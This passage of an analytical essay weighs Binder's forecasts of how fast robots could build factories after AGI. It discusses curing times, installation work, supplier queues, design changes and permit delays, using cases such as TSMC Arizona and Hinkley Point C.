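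Rehearsing in simulation could let builders learn before they pour any concrete. Evidence from chip factories gives this some support, because yield in young processes rose with engineering work and not with output alone. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by a yield engineer, lists defect analysis, factory planning and construction planning among the tasks that AI could speed up. Binder expects simulators to help robots practice short movements such as grasping, but a reader of his article replied that today's simulations don't match real physics closely enough for many handling tasks. A simulated crew can also learn only about faults that the simulation includes, and it would probably leave out a fault like the overlooked cooling hose at Intel.

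### What would still take time

Concrete takes the same time to harden whether people or robots pour it. Binder also lists furnace linings that have to cure, catalysts that need conditioning and chip factories whose yield takes time to rise. An advanced chip currently spends about 90 days in production. Most of these delays are shorter than present construction times, and builders can avoid some of them, for example by casting concrete sections elsewhere while other crews prepare the ground. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could put up factory structures in three to six months. Meta's second row of tents went up in two to four months, which makes this estimate credible for simple shells but not for everything inside them.

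Fitting out the inside is harder to automate and has delayed many human projects. Binder estimates that about a third of the tasks in a self-reproducing economy need movement and manual skill. Half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can remove most surprises. About 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is in maintenance and repair jobs, whose workers often install new equipment as well. He expects companies to build the same few industrial structures on many sites, but considers installation and repair a separate, harder problem. Work on pipes and cables delayed Hinkley Point C, and installing machines delayed TSMC's first Arizona factory, which is good evidence that this stage could limit how fast new factories are built.

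Each new factory would also still need testing, which often reveals faults in work that crews finished long before. Robots might do the repairs faster, but they would have to wait for the test results.

Binder's calculation counts manufacturing time but not order queues at suppliers. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. Leaving out the queues makes sense for an economy in which every supplier grows at the same pace. It is too optimistic for the first few years, when Meta's finished tents are already waiting for power and robot makers would be competing for gearboxes. Chips could be a lasting constraint, because Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chip production probably has the longest delay of any part of the loop.

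Design changes may be the hardest constraint to deal with, because the forecast of acceleration depends on them. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the factory stock also doubles about once a year, a new generation of factories may have to make a different robot before the last generation has reached full output. Judging by Terwiesch and Xu's model of chip factories, an owner might then do better to freeze the design for a while. This would preserve know-how but give up some of the expected fall in cost. Data-center operators already face this problem with new chips, and most have chosen to change their buildings.

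The evidence for delay is strongest for permits, but Binder's faster scenarios remove all regulatory delay. Licensing held up Barakah's first reactor, and TSMC partly blamed permits for its slow progress in Arizona. Binder argues that regulation would slow automated industry without stopping it, because any state or country that refused the factories would lose them to one that didn't. He may be right about where the factories would go, but his argument doesn't establish how long construction would take in even the most permissive country. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.
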